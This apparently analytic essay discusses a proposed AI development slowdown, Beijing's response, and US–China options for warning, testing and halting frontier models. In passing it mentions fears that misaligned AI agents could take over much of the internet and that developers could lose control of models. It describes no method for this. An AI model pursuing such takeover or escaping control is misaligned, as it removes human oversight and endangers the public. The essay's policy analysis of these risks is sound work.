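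Amodei's essay of 12 September asks for a slowdown. First, outside evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside each frontier company to check that it keeps its safety promises. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also repeats his call to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and wants Washington to act against smuggling and remote access.

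This changes the timing of the entente argument. In 2024, Amodei expected democracies to build an overwhelming lead first and offer their rivals terms afterwards. As late as May 2026, Anthropic described the task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". By September, he wanted democracies to start using that advantage. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet, which would leave no time to win a decisive lead first. He also included coordination with China in the plan, though as its last and least certain step.

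The first step might help with the last of these, because the evaluators would learn how to check a slowdown from inside a company. But Beijing would be unlikely to trust inspectors invited by American companies, so it would want to send its own, and Washington would then want to send inspectors to China.

### Beijing's answer

On 14 September a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", as translated in NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

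Guo answered the part about China as a threat and neither accepted nor ruled out a slowdown by both countries. The newspaper didn't dismiss loss of control, either. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that it argued shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The argument suits a country that wants chips, but someone convinced that loss of control wasn't a real risk would have had no reason to make it.

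Amodei's proposal was also a poor test of Beijing's willingness, because it came with demands for tighter chip controls. As a rough guess, a Chinese government open to a joint slowdown would still have had an 80% chance of rejecting it, and an unwilling one a 95% chance. On those figures, the rejection should lower someone's estimate that Beijing is open to a slowdown from 50% to only about 46%. A proposal for both countries to slow down without tightening chip controls would be a better test, but Washington hasn't made one.

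### Whether China makes slowing impossible

Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down too. In January he had said that authoritarian countries would keep going. Even if they would, that doesn't by itself rule out some slowdown by the United States.

A country that slows its AI development alone can delay its progress by the length of its lead before its rival catches up. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States was six and a half months ahead. If the United States halved its speed from that position while China continued at full speed, the gap would close by half a month each month, and China would draw level after 13 months. By then American AI would have progressed six and a half months less than it otherwise would have. A complete halt would cause the same delay, but China would draw level in half the time.

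An American slowdown could gain more time if China's speed depends partly on America's. Chinese developers might slow down if they had fewer new American models to distil. Suppose their speed fell to 80% of what it had been, which is an invented figure. A United States working at half speed would then stay ahead for about 22 months and gain nearly 11 months of delay. If the United States also worked at 80% of its previous speed, it could keep its lead indefinitely.

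The slowdown that Anthropic has promised is far smaller than this. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei said the company would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve future ones, as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds this hopelessly inadequate. If it took six more generations of models to reach dangerous abilities, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days, less than half of the American lead over China, so the threat from China can't explain why the promise is so small. The nearer obstacle is competition among American laboratories, each of which would lose ground by slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A federal law could remove that obstacle without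 Beijing's help.

China becomes an obstacle when the delay has to be long. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger, but that is already a longer delay than the American lead allows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as he could without losing.

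Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. An advantage of Lifland's plan is that it would test Beijing's willingness to slow down, which nobody has done. But it would also use up part of the lead that Washington might need if Beijing didn't slow down, so the pause would have to be short, and the American negotiators would have to know its end date, even if the Chinese negotiators didn't.

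### Warning, testing and stopping

Governments could agree to warn each other about AI, to test it, or to stop building it. A government that gives a warning risks little except embarrassment, and even one that considers AI perfectly manageable would want to receive warnings. Testing is a larger concession, because both sides have to reveal what their models can do and agree on what is dangerous. To stop, a government has to give up something it believes it could have. A testing agreement that requires each country to withhold any model that fails is close to an agreement to stop.

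| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Agreed in September 2026 | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Testing | Voluntary audits at home; Bessent expects to share methods with China | Compulsory tests at home, mostly of content; proposed shared testing in general terms in its 2025 Action Plan |
| Stopping | Trump refuses to put on brakes | No offer; rejected Amodei's call |

Both governments have agreed to warn each other, but neither has agreed to let the other's tests affect what its companies build. The United States is ahead in testing for dangerous abilities such as hacking, while China has gone further in making tests compulsory. Trump's "joint guardrails" could move both governments towards testing if they are written down.

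Beijing's biggest step toward slowing down would be a domestic regulation that extended the existing security assessment to models companies use only internally, added tests for loss of control, and let the regulator halt training. China wouldn't need American permission, but the regulation would burden its own developers while they were behind. The American equivalent would be a law that made the accord's audits compulsory and let the government withhold a model from everyone, including Americans, because its developer might lose control of it. Either government could then offer to suspend a particular training run if the other suspended a similar one, and would have the legal power to do so.
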